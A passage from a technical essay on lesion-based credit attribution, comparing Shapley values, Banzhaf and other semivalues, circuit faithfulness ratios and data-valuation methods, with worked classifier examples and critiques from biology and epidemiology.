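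Miller and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they retested the circuit for the gift sentences, a few prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit looked faithful on average, but on many prompts it did not behave like the full model. They also found that averaging before dividing gave lower scores than dividing first. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, averages the ratios of individual prompts. It says that normalisation "typically" keeps the measure between 0 and 1, which is true only when no denominator is close to zero.

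*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared the ratio with the plain difference between the circuit's score and the model's. Prompts with extremely poor ratios didn't have very different logits, and the paper attributes the extremes to normalisation. In rare cases the full model scored the wrong answer above the right one.

There are several ways to tame the ratio, and each has a price. *Query Circuits* (2025) replaces it with

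1 − min( |1 − f|, 1 ),

which always lies between 0 and 1. A circuit that matches the model gets 1, but a circuit twice as strong as the model gets 0, the same as the fully ablated model. If the denominator is tiny, nearly every circuit gets 0, and the score hides the instability. An experimenter could instead leave out the prompts with a tiny denominator, but the remaining ones may not be typical.

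Some misleading comparisons don't come from rescaling. For one model, one task and one type of replacement, averaging before taking the ratio makes f increase linearly with m(C), so the ratio ranks circuits exactly as their raw scores do. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested such rankings by editing known circuits to produce candidates of equal size, then comparing each candidate's score with how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. In one test model, the scores put 4.5% of the pairs of candidates in the wrong order when the replacement values came from other prompts, 9.9% when they were averages and 18.2% when they were zeros. Changing the denominator would not have corrected these errors. The choice of replacement can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report several complementary checks instead of a single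 score in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis.

### Keeping a working core in place

An experimenter can also avoid the fully ablated network by keeping a core of components intact in every coalition and treating only the other components as players. The Shapley calculation is the same, but it starts from v(core), so the credits sum to v(N) − v(core).

If the classifier always keeps A, only two orders remain. Adding B first gains 60 points, and then adding C gains 24. Adding C first gains 30 points, and then adding B gains 54. B's average gain is 57 points and C's is 27.

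| Core | Credit of A | Credit of B | Credit of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 28 | 13 | 84 |
| A | – | 57 | 27 | 84 |
| B | 72 | – | 12 | 84 |
| A and B | – | – | 24 | 24 |

When A is the core, the total stays at 84 because A alone scores 10, the same as the empty classifier, but A's former 43 points go to B and C. Neither set of credits is wrong. With no core, B's credit reflects that B is useless unless A is present. Making A the core treats A as always present, which suits an engineer who will never remove A and wants to know whether to keep B or C.

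The example also suggests that a good core puts the system in a state where other components can make a difference. It doesn't have to perform well by itself, since A scores no better than guessing. In the language models that Zhang and colleagues studied, nearly all the indispensable parts were in the first two layers. Keeping those layers as a core would avoid many of the coalitions in which nothing can help, and the remaining layers would share the credit for what they add.

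Many studies have a core without calling it one. It consists of everything the experimenter doesn't count as a component. For Mixtral's experts, the core was the attention layers, and for the worms it was the other eight pairs of sensory neurons. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* makes the choice explicit by automatically including the features of the embedding and the first layer in every Pythia circuit it tests.

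The drawback is that the core gets no credit and its members can't be compared with the other components. The credits also depend heavily on the choice of core. C's credit is 27 with A as the core and 12 with B. An experimenter who picks the core after seeing the credits can favour almost any component, so the core should be chosen for a reason outside the analysis, such as which parts the system can't run without.

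### Limiting how many components are missing

An experimenter can also limit how many components are missing at once, rather than protect particular ones. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* defines a credit that averages the effect of adding each component over only the orders in which it takes one of the last k places, so at most k components are missing at any time, including the one being added. With k = 1 this is leave-one-out, and with k = n it is the Shapley value.

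| Depth k | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 54 | 24 | 162 |
| 2 | 64.5 | 42 | 19.5 | 126 |
| 3 | 43 | 28 | 13 | 84 |

The sum follows a simple rule. At each place in the order, the average gain is the difference between the average scores of two successive coalition sizes, and over the last k places these differences telescope. Each gain also counts n/k times as much as in the ordinary average, because the experimenter divides by k places instead of n. The credits therefore sum to

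(n/k) × ( v(N) − average score with k random components removed ).

For the classifier at depth 2, the credits sum to 3/2 × (94 − 10) = 126. Multiplying them by k/n removes the inflation. Their sum is then the average damage from removing k components at random, which is meaningful even when the empty score is not. The scaled credits here are again 43, 28 and 13, because the first component added to the empty classifier never raises the score.

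The same study applied these ideas to a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. The model calculates the fastest growth that the cell's chemical reactions allow, and the researchers deleted genes by blocking the reactions that depend on them. Deleting any one of 101 essential genes stopped growth. At depth 1, each of these genes therefore gets credit for all of the cell's growth, and the credits sum to at least 101 times that growth. The study reports credits as shares of the total, and the essential genes held 96% at depth 1 and 94.8% in the full analysis.

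In the full analysis, the 101 essential genes split 94.8% of the growth equally, so each gets just under 1%. The symmetry axiom requires the equal split. When two essential genes are both missing, restoring either one alone changes nothing, so the two make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither.

Deleting several genes at once mattered because many genes back each other up. Deleting one gene at a time identified 131 genes that contribute to growth, while the full analysis identified 215. The gap was wider when the researchers scored the production of 41 individual substances, such as amino acids and lipids. Single deletions linked 148 genes to at least one of these substances, and multiple deletions linked 341. In some of these tasks, single deletions found only a fifth of the contributing genes, and that fifth held 40% of the credit.

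The researchers concluded that depths of 4 to 10 are enough, depending on the system. For growth, the essential genes help to explain why such shallow depths are enough. A non-essential gene can only affect growth when all 101 essential genes are intact, which usually happens near the end of a random order. When a non-essential gene joins after that point, only about five other genes are missing on average. When it joins earlier, it adds nothing to its credit.

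### Stopping when the network collapses

A fixed depth stops every order after the same number of removals, although one order may destroy a network after 50 and another after 2,000. Ghorbani and Zou's truncation instead stops each order when the score reaches a limit. They don't divide by the shorter length of the order, so their credits don't grow as the limited-depth credits do. For the classifier, stopping when the accuracy reaches 10 would leave the credits unchanged at 43, 28 and 13, because the skipped steps add nothing.

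Ghorbani and Zou give the truncation threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% accuracy in one passage and 10% in another. The intact network's accuracy is 74%, so its credits would sum to a little more than 54 points with the 20% threshold, a little more than 64 with the 10% threshold, and nearly 74 without truncation. The choice of threshold may barely affect the ranking, but anyone who converts the credits into percentages needs to know which one applied.

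The sum isn't exact either, because Ghorbani and Zou save more time by sampling some filters more than others. They wanted to find the 100 most important filters, so they didn't need a precise credit for each one. After each random order, the algorithm updates a range of plausible credits for each filter and keeps sampling only those whose range still includes the credit of the hundredth-ranked filter. Clearly important or useless filters soon drop out. In SqueezeNet, this took about 9% of the samples that ordinary sampling needs, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ordinary one. But the gains along an order telescope only if all of them are counted, so credits averaged over different orders for different filters add up to the expected total only approximately.

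The method still found filters that matter despite the shortcuts. Removing the ten filters with the highest credits cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Reducing the network to random guessing took about twice as many removals with a gradient-based method as with the Shapley ranking. These tests depend only on the order of the credits, so the results would be the same whatever the credits summed to.

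## Credit rules that do not add up to a total

An experimenter who needs only a ranking of the components, as Ghorbani and Zou did, could drop the efficiency axiom and keep Shapley's other conditions. Game theorists call the credit rules that meet those conditions semivalues. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979; journal version 1981) identifies all of them.

Dubey and colleagues regarded efficiency as a natural requirement for a rule about fair division, but they were interested in a player's prospects in a particular role, and the prospects of different players need not add up to a fixed total. They kept four conditions. The rule must be linear, and therefore additive, and it must treat components symmetrically. If adding a component never lowers the score, no credit may be negative. If every component adds a fixed amount whatever else is intact, each component's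 credit must equal the amount it adds.

### One probability for every component

Suppose each component arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. A component that arrives at time t finds each of the others already in place with probability t, so its average gain at that moment is

φ(i, t) = Σ t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. Dubey and colleagues proved that every semivalue is an average of φ(i, t) over some probability distribution for t. Every distribution gives a semivalue, and different distributions give different ones.

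Shapley's rule draws t, the probability that each other component is intact, from the uniform distribution, because components that arrive at uniformly random moments form a random order. Leave-one-out fixes t at 1, so all other components are always intact. The Banzhaf value fixes t at 1/2, which makes all coalitions of the other components equally likely. Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946 as a measure of voting power, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964.

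In the three-component classifier, A gains 60 points if only B is intact, 30 if only C is, and 60 + 30 − 6 = 84 if both are. Its average gain at time t is therefore 90t − 6t². The average gain is 60t − 6t² for B and 30t − 6t² for C.

| Rule | t | A | B | C | Sum | Weight of v(∅) in each credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the empty classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 43.5 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 85.5 | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ |
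| Leave-one-out | 1 | 84 | 54 | 24 | 162 | 0 |
| Shapley | uniform from 0 to 1 | 43 | 28 | 13 | 84 | 1/n |

The last column is the probability that no other components are present when a component is added, which is (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹ for a fixed t. With 20 components, an error of 10 points in the empty score shifts each Shapley credit by half a point and each Banzhaf credit by 0.00002 points, but it doesn't affect leave-one-out credits because they don't use the empty score.

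The theorem covers rules that apply to systems of every size, so counting an extra idle component must not change the credits of the others. Dubey and colleagues show that for a fixed number of components, any non-negative weights on the coalition sizes are allowed, as long as they sum to one. Credits that limit how many components are missing at once meet only this weaker condition. At depth 2, component A of the classifier gets 64.5 points. Adding a component D that never affects the score raises A's credit to 71, because a limit of two missing components now leaves more of the useful ones intact on average.

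### The sum of the credits is a slope

The sum of a semivalue's credits depends on the expected score f(t), the average score when each component is independently kept with probability t. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced this way of extending a game in 1972. In the classifier, A and B are both intact with probability t², A and C likewise, and all three with probability t³, so

f(t) = 10 + 60t² + 30t² − 6t³ = 10 + 90t² − 6t³.

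The function runs from the empty score, f(0) = 10, to the intact score, f(1) = 94.

Now raise the probability of keeping component i by a small amount ε and leave the others at t. The expected score rises by ε × φ(i, t), because ε is the extra chance that i is there to make its gain. Raising all the probabilities together adds these effects up, so

f′(t) = Σ φ(i, t).

The credits of a rule fixed at t therefore sum to the slope of the expected score at t. For the classifier, the slope is 180t − 18t², which is 85.5 at t = 1/2 and 162 at t = 1.

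The sum of leave-one-out credits is a rate, not an amount of performance. If each component of the classifier fails independently 1% of the time, expected accuracy drops by about 1.6 points, which is 1% of the 162-point sum. An engineer might want to know this rate, but it can't serve as a total to divide among the components.

Shapley's rule averages the slope of f evenly from 0 to 1, and that average equals the total rise, f(1) − f(0) = v(N) − v(∅). Adding the marginal contributions along any one order gives the same total, because the intermediate values cancel.

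No other distribution for t has this property. If a score is 1 when a certain group of k components is intact and 0 otherwise, its expected value is tᵏ, which has slope k tᵏ⁻¹. For the credits to sum to 1, the average of tᵏ⁻¹ must be 1/k for every group size k. Only the uniform distribution on the interval has those averages. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, prove more generally that if the credits from two semivalues have the same sum for every possible score, the two semivalues are the same.

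The Banzhaf credits sum to 85.5, close to 84, because the classifier's components interact mostly in pairs. If they interacted only in pairs, the slope would be a straight line, so its value at the midpoint would equal its average and the two rules would match on every component. They differ only because of the 6-point loss when all three components are intact. Shapley's rule subtracts 2 points from each component for this loss, and the Banzhaf value subtracts 1.5.

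### Starting from a half-removed network

We can also use the expected score to avoid the empty network and still have credits that add up to a definite total. To do this, we follow the slope from a later starting point, such as t = 0.5, instead of from 0. In the classifier, f(0.5) is 31.75, so the credits add up to 94 − 31.75 = 62.25 points.

| Starting point | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
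| t = 0 (Shapley) | 43 | 28 | 13 | 84 |
| t = 0.5 | 32 | 20.75 | 9.5 | 62.25 |

To estimate each credit, the experimenter draws t uniformly between 0.5 and 1, keeps each of the other components with probability t, and measures the score with and without component i. The credit is the average difference times 0.5, the length of the interval. The credits add up to the score of the intact system minus the average score when a coin flip decides whether to keep each component. Held and Yang similarly stop removing attention heads at half. The empty score still enters each credit, but for the classifier its weight falls from 1/3 to 1/24.

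This rule violates one of the four conditions. A component that always adds exactly 10 points gets a credit of 5, because only half of the path counts. Doubling the credits fixes this and gives a proper semivalue, the one that spreads t evenly from 0.5 to 1, but the credits then sum to 124.5, which is no longer a difference between two scores of the system. By the uniqueness result above, no starting point later than 0 can meet the condition and also make the credits sum to such a difference.

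### Why data valuation gave up the total

The largest body of experiments on semivalues comes from data valuation, which credits training examples instead of parts of a network. Its score v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. Kwon and Zou set v(∅) to the performance of the best constant prediction.

Kwon and Zou give two reasons for dropping efficiency. First, requiring the data values to sum to the model's performance "might not be sensible nor verifiable in practice", and rescaling all the values would identify the same bad examples anyway. Second, adding one example to a large training set hardly changes the model, so the gains at large coalition sizes are tiny compared with their random variation. They took sets of 200 examples, gave a tenth of them wrong labels, and found a clear gap between the gains from good and mislabelled examples when the training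 set was small. The two groups overlapped once it had more than about 150 examples. Efficiency forces Shapley's rule to give all coalition sizes equal weight, including these noisy large ones.

Beta Shapley replaces the uniform distribution for t with a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(1,1) is Shapley's rule. Raising the first parameter moves weight towards small coalitions, and raising the second moves it towards large ones. Kwon and Zou tested the rules with simple classifiers on 15 datasets, again with 10% of the labels flipped. In one test, they used the credits to find the mislabelled examples and scored the results by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the bad examples and raises few false alarms. In another, they trained on a quarter of the data, chosen according to the credits.

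| Rule | Coalitions with most weight | Mean F1 for wrong labels | Mean accuracy, quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | very small | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | small | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | all sizes equally | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | large | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | all but one example | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random selection | – | – | 0.722 |

Leave-one-out and Beta(1,4) produced worse training sets than random selection. Shapley's rule was slightly better than the others when Kwon and Zou deleted the lowest-ranked examples from the full dataset one by one, a task in which large coalitions matter.

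Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, start from a different kind of noise. Neural network training involves random steps, so training twice on the same examples gives different scores. They ranked CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley's rule and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

To explain this, Wang and Jia define a safety margin. Two examples count as distinguishable if one contributes at least τ more than the other on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the scores that could reverse the ranking of such a pair, measured by its Euclidean length over all 2ⁿ scores. The margin is τ for leave-one-out and τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia prove is the largest for any semivalue. With 20 examples, their formulas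 give τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Shapley's rule and 512τ for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so a small error in any one score has little effect on the credits. With 20 examples, Shapley's rule gives 1/20 of the weight in each credit to the example's contribution to the empty coalition.

Wang and Jia acknowledge that this is a worst-case guarantee, which allows for adversarial noise. In their practical tests, the advantage was smaller than the rank correlations suggest. When credits were used as sampling weights in training, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets, including one tie with Shapley's rule, but it usually led the next-best method by less than one percentage point. In finding mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value was best on six datasets and Shapley's rule on three. On one dataset of fraud cases, Shapley's rule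 had an F1 of 0.65, against 0.47 for the Banzhaf value.

The Banzhaf value also takes little compute to estimate. The experimenter samples coalitions by keeping each component with probability 1/2. The estimated credit of component i is the average score of the sampled coalitions that contain i, minus the average score of those that don't. Each score contributes to every component's estimate, so this method needs about 1/n as many scores as sampling pairs for each component separately.

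Later work on data has mostly confirmed the pattern. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) changed the performance measure and looked at how much the rankings moved. The Banzhaf value's rankings were more stable than those of Shapley's rule and Beta(4,1) on nearly every dataset. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, different measures agreed most on medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. The argument against efficiency is now standard background, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) repeats it. But researchers still use Shapley's rule. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) mentions Beta Shapley as an alternative but keeps Shapley's weights to study how one data owner's credit changes as more owners join.

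### Half the examples and half the network

The Banzhaf value gives almost no weight to the empty score, but most of the networks it averages over may be just as broken as the fully ablated one. It fixes t at 1/2, so the number of intact components follows a binomial distribution, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out for training examples. In a large system this distribution is very narrow. In Inception-v3, more than 99% of all coalitions have between 8,400 and 8,810 of the 17,216 filters intact. Since the network collapses after losing about a tenth of its filters, practically every coalition that the Banzhaf value averages over is broken.

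For Inception-v3, the expected score f(t) should stay near zero until t is about 0.9 and then climb to 74. The slope at t = 1/2 is close to zero, so the Banzhaf credits sum to about zero, and any differences among them come from chance effects in networks that no longer recognise anything. Leave-one-out has a different problem near t = 1. Removing 20 random filters from this network made no difference, so most filters would get no credit. Shapley's rule covers the whole interval, so it includes the climb wherever it occurs. This is an argument for efficiency even for someone who doesn't care about the total.

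Removing training data is different from removing filters. A model trained on 25,000 images instead of 50,000 is usually somewhat worse but otherwise normal, while a network with half its filters missing is in a state that nobody designed it for. The safety-margin theorem doesn't carry over to filters either, because it applies only to pairs that differ by at least τ at every coalition size. If all networks with fewer than 90% of their filters score alike, no two filters meet that condition for any τ above zero.

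Beta Shapley's best settings would make the problem worse by putting more weight on the empty score. Beta(16,1) gives that score a weight of 16/(n + 15) in each credit. With 200 components that is 7.4%, compared with 0.5% for Shapley's rule. For the classifier, which can do nothing without A and at least one other component, the credits shrink to 5.3, 3.5 and 1.7. Kwon and Zou's principle of putting the weight where components make a measurable difference does carry over. Training examples make that difference in small coalitions, while network components usually make it in large ones.

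An experimenter could follow that principle by fixing t close to 1, say at 0.95. About 860 of Inception-v3's filters would then be missing at a time, which would probably damage the network without destroying it. The credits would sum to the slope at 0.95, and with so many components the empty score would have no measurable weight.

The difference between the two averages also works as an estimate here, although Wang and Jia present it as unique to the Banzhaf value. It requires only that the experimenter keep each component independently with the same probability t, strictly between 0 and 1. Whether i is intact is then independent of which other components are intact, so the difference estimates the average gain at t. At t = 0.95, only about 50 of 1,000 sampled networks lack a given filter, so one of the two averages rests on few scores.

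*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) takes a similar approach. Its method, COAR, ablates random subsets containing a fixed fraction of a model's components and learns the components' credits from the resulting outputs. The experimenter chooses this fraction. According to the paper, if it is too large, performance can drop until the ablated model is "no longer representative of the original model". For credits assigned to data, Wang and Jia note that fitting a linear function to the scores of coalitions sampled at t = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf values.

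Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show that data valuation has a problem similar to that of the broken network. Suppose an analyst fits a regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the fit has no unique solution, so the analyst must decide how to score such small coalitions. The analyst could use a different kind of regression for them or give them the same score as the empty set. Neither choice affects the model that the analyst uses in the end. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default.

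Diehl and Wilson tested how much the choice matters by treating every coalition below a cut-off size as an untrained model and varying the cut-off up to a tenth of the dataset. They scaled the Shapley credits to average 1 unit per example. In a dataset of credit records, moving the cut-off changed the median example's Shapley credit by about 5 units and some examples' credit by up to 15. Banzhaf rankings barely changed, and leave-one-out is unaffected because it uses only the full set and the sets that lack one example.

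The Banzhaf value lost that advantage when Diehl and Wilson changed the scale of the score, for example from a squared error to its square root. Its rankings then shifted about as much as Shapley's. Leave-one-out rankings can't change under such a rescaling, because they depend only on the order of the scores after each removal, and any increasing function preserves that order. Taking logarithms of the classifier's scores changes every leave-one-out credit but keeps the ranking A, B, C.

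Experimenters don't have to choose a single rule before running the lesions, because every semivalue is a weighted sum of coalition scores. The same sampled coalitions can serve several rules, provided the sampling has some chance of reaching every coalition to which a rule gives weight. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get more accurate estimates from such samples. Its framework covers model components as well as data and input features, and "efficiency" in the title means statistical precision, not the axiom. The method fits a simple formula to the sampled scores, calculates the formula's credits exactly, and uses the samples to correct the remaining error. It also learns which coalitions are worth sampling. With the same number of scores, it had lower errors than existing methods for several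 rules. If the Shapley ranking and a ranking at t = 0.95 then disagree, the cause is the nearly empty networks or interactions deep in the system, and the experimenter can look at which components moved.

### Forcing the credits back to a total

Some experimenters want to use the Banzhaf value because it takes little compute to estimate, but also want credits that add up to v(N) − v(∅). They can rescale the credits by a common factor or add the same amount to each. Here are both corrections for the classifier, with an idle fourth component, D.

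| Credits | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 43.5 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | 42.74 | 28 | 13.26 | 0 | 84 |
| Banzhaf, equal amount subtracted | 43.125 | 28.125 | 13.125 | −0.375 | 84 |
| Shapley | 43 | 28 | 13 | 0 | 84 |

Subtracting an equal amount from every component gives D a credit of −0.375, although D never does anything. The correction is small here because the Banzhaf sum happens to be close to 84. Correcting leave-one-out the same way subtracts 19.5 points from every component, which leaves C with 4.5 and gives D −19.5, as if D were harmful.

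Rescaling keeps D's credit at zero and preserves the ranking, but it breaks linearity. The classifier's score is the sum of two measures, one containing the gains of 60 and 30 points and the other containing only the loss of 6. On the gains alone, the Banzhaf credits are 45, 30 and 15, which already sum to 90 and need no rescaling. On the loss alone, each of the three components gets −1.5, and rescaling the sum from −4.5 to −6 changes each credit to −2. Adding the two sets of credits after rescaling gives 43, 28 and 13, but rescaling the credits for the whole score gives 42.74, 28 and 13.26. In a real study, a component's credit for overall accuracy would therefore no longer be the average of its credits for the separate classes.

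The rescaling factor can also be very large. If the Banzhaf credits in Inception-v3 happened to sum to 0.1 points, multiplying them by 740 would give the right total only by amplifying noise.

Since only Shapley's rule meets all four axioms, any other rule whose credits add up to v(N) − v(∅) must violate symmetry, linearity or the null-component condition. An experimenter who reports corrected credits should therefore say which property the correction violates. An experimenter who wants all four axioms to hold might as well estimate Shapley values directly.

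### Deriving Shapley's rule without the efficiency axiom

Game theorists have derived Shapley's rule from other conditions, without assuming efficiency. These conditions make it clearer what a sceptic has to reject.

Alvin Roth's *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility* (1977) considers a person who compares positions in different games. Roth assumes that the person is neutral towards ordinary risk, so a coin flip between two games is worth the average of the two. He also assumes neutrality towards what he calls strategic risk, so being one of r players who can earn 1 unit only if all of them cooperate is worth exactly 1/r. Under these assumptions, the worth of each position is its Shapley value. None of the assumptions involves dividing a total. The figure 1/r takes the place of efficiency here, because it is the average of tʳ⁻¹ that singled out the uniform distribution.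 A person who is pessimistic about getting r players to agree would value the position at less than 1/r. Under the Banzhaf value, for example, it is worth 1/2ʳ⁻¹.

Ezra Einy and Ori Haimanko's *Characterization of the Shapley–Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom* (2011) replaces efficiency with a gain-loss axiom for voting games, in which a coalition either wins or loses. Under this axiom, if one player's power rises from one game to another, some other player's power must fall, though not necessarily by the same amount.

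Casajus (2014), in *The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity*, extends the idea to games in general, where the axiom applies whenever two games have the same total worth. He also drops additivity, and can instead require that if the difference between two players' marginal contributions is the same in two games, the difference between their credits is the same too. Economists are still working on such replacements, as in Shan, Kang and Shi's 2025 paper *Modifications of several axiomatizations of the Shapley value by weakening the efficiency axiom*.

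Together with Shapley's other conditions, the gain-loss axiom implies a fixed total, although it looks much weaker. If a score is worth 1 only when three particular components are all intact, the three get equal credits by symmetry. Under a second score, to which each of the three always adds 1/3, each gets exactly 1/3. Both scores are worth 1 for the intact system and 0 for the empty one. If the three got more than 1/3 each under the first score, all of them would gain relative to the second and no component would lose, which the axiom forbids. If they got less, all three would lose and no component would gain, which it also forbids. The credits must therefore be 1/3 each, and additivity extends the result to every score, as in Narahari's proof.

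The other rules fail this axiom in a way that matters for networks, as a comparison of two three-component networks shows. One works only if all three components are intact, and the other works if any two are.

| Rule | Credit of each component, all three needed | Credit of each component, any two enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |

Both networks score 0 when fully ablated and 1 when intact, and Shapley's rule gives them identical credits. Leave-one-out shows that one network is fragile and the other has a redundant component. An experimenter who wants the credits to reflect that difference has to reject the gain-loss axiom, and efficiency along with it.

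## Whether causal credit has to add up

Two networks can have the same total credit even if their components work together differently. Suppose a network scores 10 with components A and B both removed and 90 with both intact. The efficiency axiom requires their credits to sum to 80, whether the network needs both components to score above 10 or either one alone is enough to score 90.

| | Both needed | Either suffices |
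|---|---|---|
| Score with neither component | 10 | 10 |
| Score with only one | 10 | 90 |
| Score with both | 90 | 90 |
| Leave-one-out credit of each | 80 | 0 |
| Gain of each over the empty network | 0 | 80 |
| Shapley credit of each | 40 | 40 |

Leave-one-out credits sum to 160 when the network needs both components, A and B, and to 0 when either suffices. Neither sum matches the 80 points that the pair adds. Shapley credits sum to 80 in both cases, but someone who sees only the credits can't tell which network they came from. The same is true of any rule that treats A and B alike and makes their credits sum to 80, because each must get 40.

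Dropping the requirement that credits sum to a fixed total doesn't solve this by itself. The Banzhaf value has no such requirement, but it also gives 40 and 40 in both networks. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) explains that every game has a dual, in which a coalition's worth is what the full system loses when that coalition leaves. If the network needs both components, removing A loses 80 points, and so does removing both. These losses match the gains from adding the same components in the network where either suffices. Adding components in one order in a game corresponds to adding them in the reverse order in its dual, so a rule that weights an order and its reverse equally gives the same credits in both. Leave-one-out only measures the effect of removing one component from the full network, so it can tell the two networks apart.

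An experimenter who wants to account for the total can also report the interaction, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), which is 80 when the network needs both components and −80 when either one is enough.

### Bricks, mortar and plant heights

Biologists disputed shares of this kind long before anyone calculated Shapley values from lesions. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, criticised a statistical method that splits the variation in a trait, such as height, into a part due to genes and a part due to the environment. He argued that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much of the wall each built by counting anything. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, we can't assign amounts to the causes of a single event.

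A network that needs both components is like the wall with the mortar mixer. Nobody could examine the intact network and find 40 points that came from A, even though a Shapley credit of 40 looks like a count of bricks. A defender of the credit can answer that it was meant as an average of two real experimental results, not as a count. Adding A to the empty network gains nothing, and adding A to a network that has B gains 80. But then the credits are no longer the parts that make up the performance, which is the most natural reading of the efficiency axiom.

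Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) contrasts such cases with forces in Newtonian physics. If gravity and an electric field both act on a particle, we can say how much each contributes to its acceleration, because each force contributes what it would produce alone. A network can be additive in the same way. If each component adds a fixed number of points regardless of which others are intact, leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley credits all agree, and they sum to v(N) − v(∅) without this being imposed as a requirement. The three-component classifier is far from additive, since its leave-one-out credits sum to almost twice the sum of its Shapley credits.

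Lewontin also objected that the shares depend on the population. Suppose one variety of plant grows to 10 cm in dry soil and 30 cm in wet soil, while another grows to 20 cm in both. In a dry field, variety accounts for all the variation in height. If half the plants of each variety stand in wet soil, both varieties average 20 cm. The analysis of variance gives half the variation to the soil, half to the interaction and none to the variety, although variety matters in both soils. Sharing the interaction equally, as Shapley's rule does, gives the variety 25% and the soil 75%. These shares add up to 100%, but they describe only one particular mixture of fields. Northcott, a philosopher who extends Lewontin's criticism, argues that such an analysis is a poor measure of causal strength and a poor guide to interventions. A farmer with only dry fields could double the height of the first variety's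 plants by switching to the second, even though variety's share is only 25%.

### Causes that account for more than all the cases

Epidemiologists have long worked with causal shares that sum to more than 100%. Kenneth Rothman's *Causes* (1976) describes a case of disease as the result of a set of conditions, which he calls component causes, that must all be present for the case to occur. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, damages the brain only when a child both has the genetic defect and eats a normal diet, and a special diet prevents most of the harm. All of the damage is therefore due to the gene, and all of it is also due to the diet. These shares correctly sum to 200%, because each case counts once for every cause whose absence would have prevented it.

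An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure, so it is a leave-one-out credit expressed as a percentage. In a made-up example, 4,000 workers fall into four groups of 1,000. There is 1 case of lung cancer among workers exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 5 among those exposed only to asbestos, 10 among those exposed only to smoking and 50 among those exposed to both.

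| Exposure removed | Cases left, out of 66 | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 12 | 54 (82%) |
| Asbestos | 22 | 44 (67%) |
| Both | 4 | 62 (94%) |

The separate fractions sum to 148%, although removing both exposures prevents only 94% of the cases. Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller's *Sequential and average attributable fractions as aids in the selection of preventive strategies* (1995) handles this by averaging over the orders in which the exposures can be removed. If smoking ends first, that prevents 54 cases, and ending asbestos exposure afterwards prevents 8 more. If asbestos exposure ends first, that prevents 44 cases, and ending smoking afterwards prevents 18 more. The averages are 36 cases for smoking, or 55%, and 26 for asbestos, or 39%. These are Shapley credits, and they sum to the 62 preventable cases. The 4 remaining cases correspond to the empty score.

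The averaged fractions don't match the effect of any single campaign. A government that ends smoking and does nothing about asbestos prevents 54 cases, not 36. If the order is known, the sequential numbers are better, because 54 and 8 also sum to 62 and each is the actual effect of one step. The same holds for lesions. Someone who will prune a network in a fixed order can credit each component with the change that occurs when it is removed, and the credits will sum to the full difference without averaging. Averaging over orders is useful when the order is unknown or there isn't one.

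### Explanations and what they are compared with

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that conditions for dividing a payoff suit the task of explaining a model. They study credits for a model's inputs, but much of the argument also applies to components. They build the requirement that credits add up to the total into the definition of the Shapley value, as an allocation of what the full group earns, rather than listing it as an axiom. They question additivity and the idea of splitting an outcome at all.

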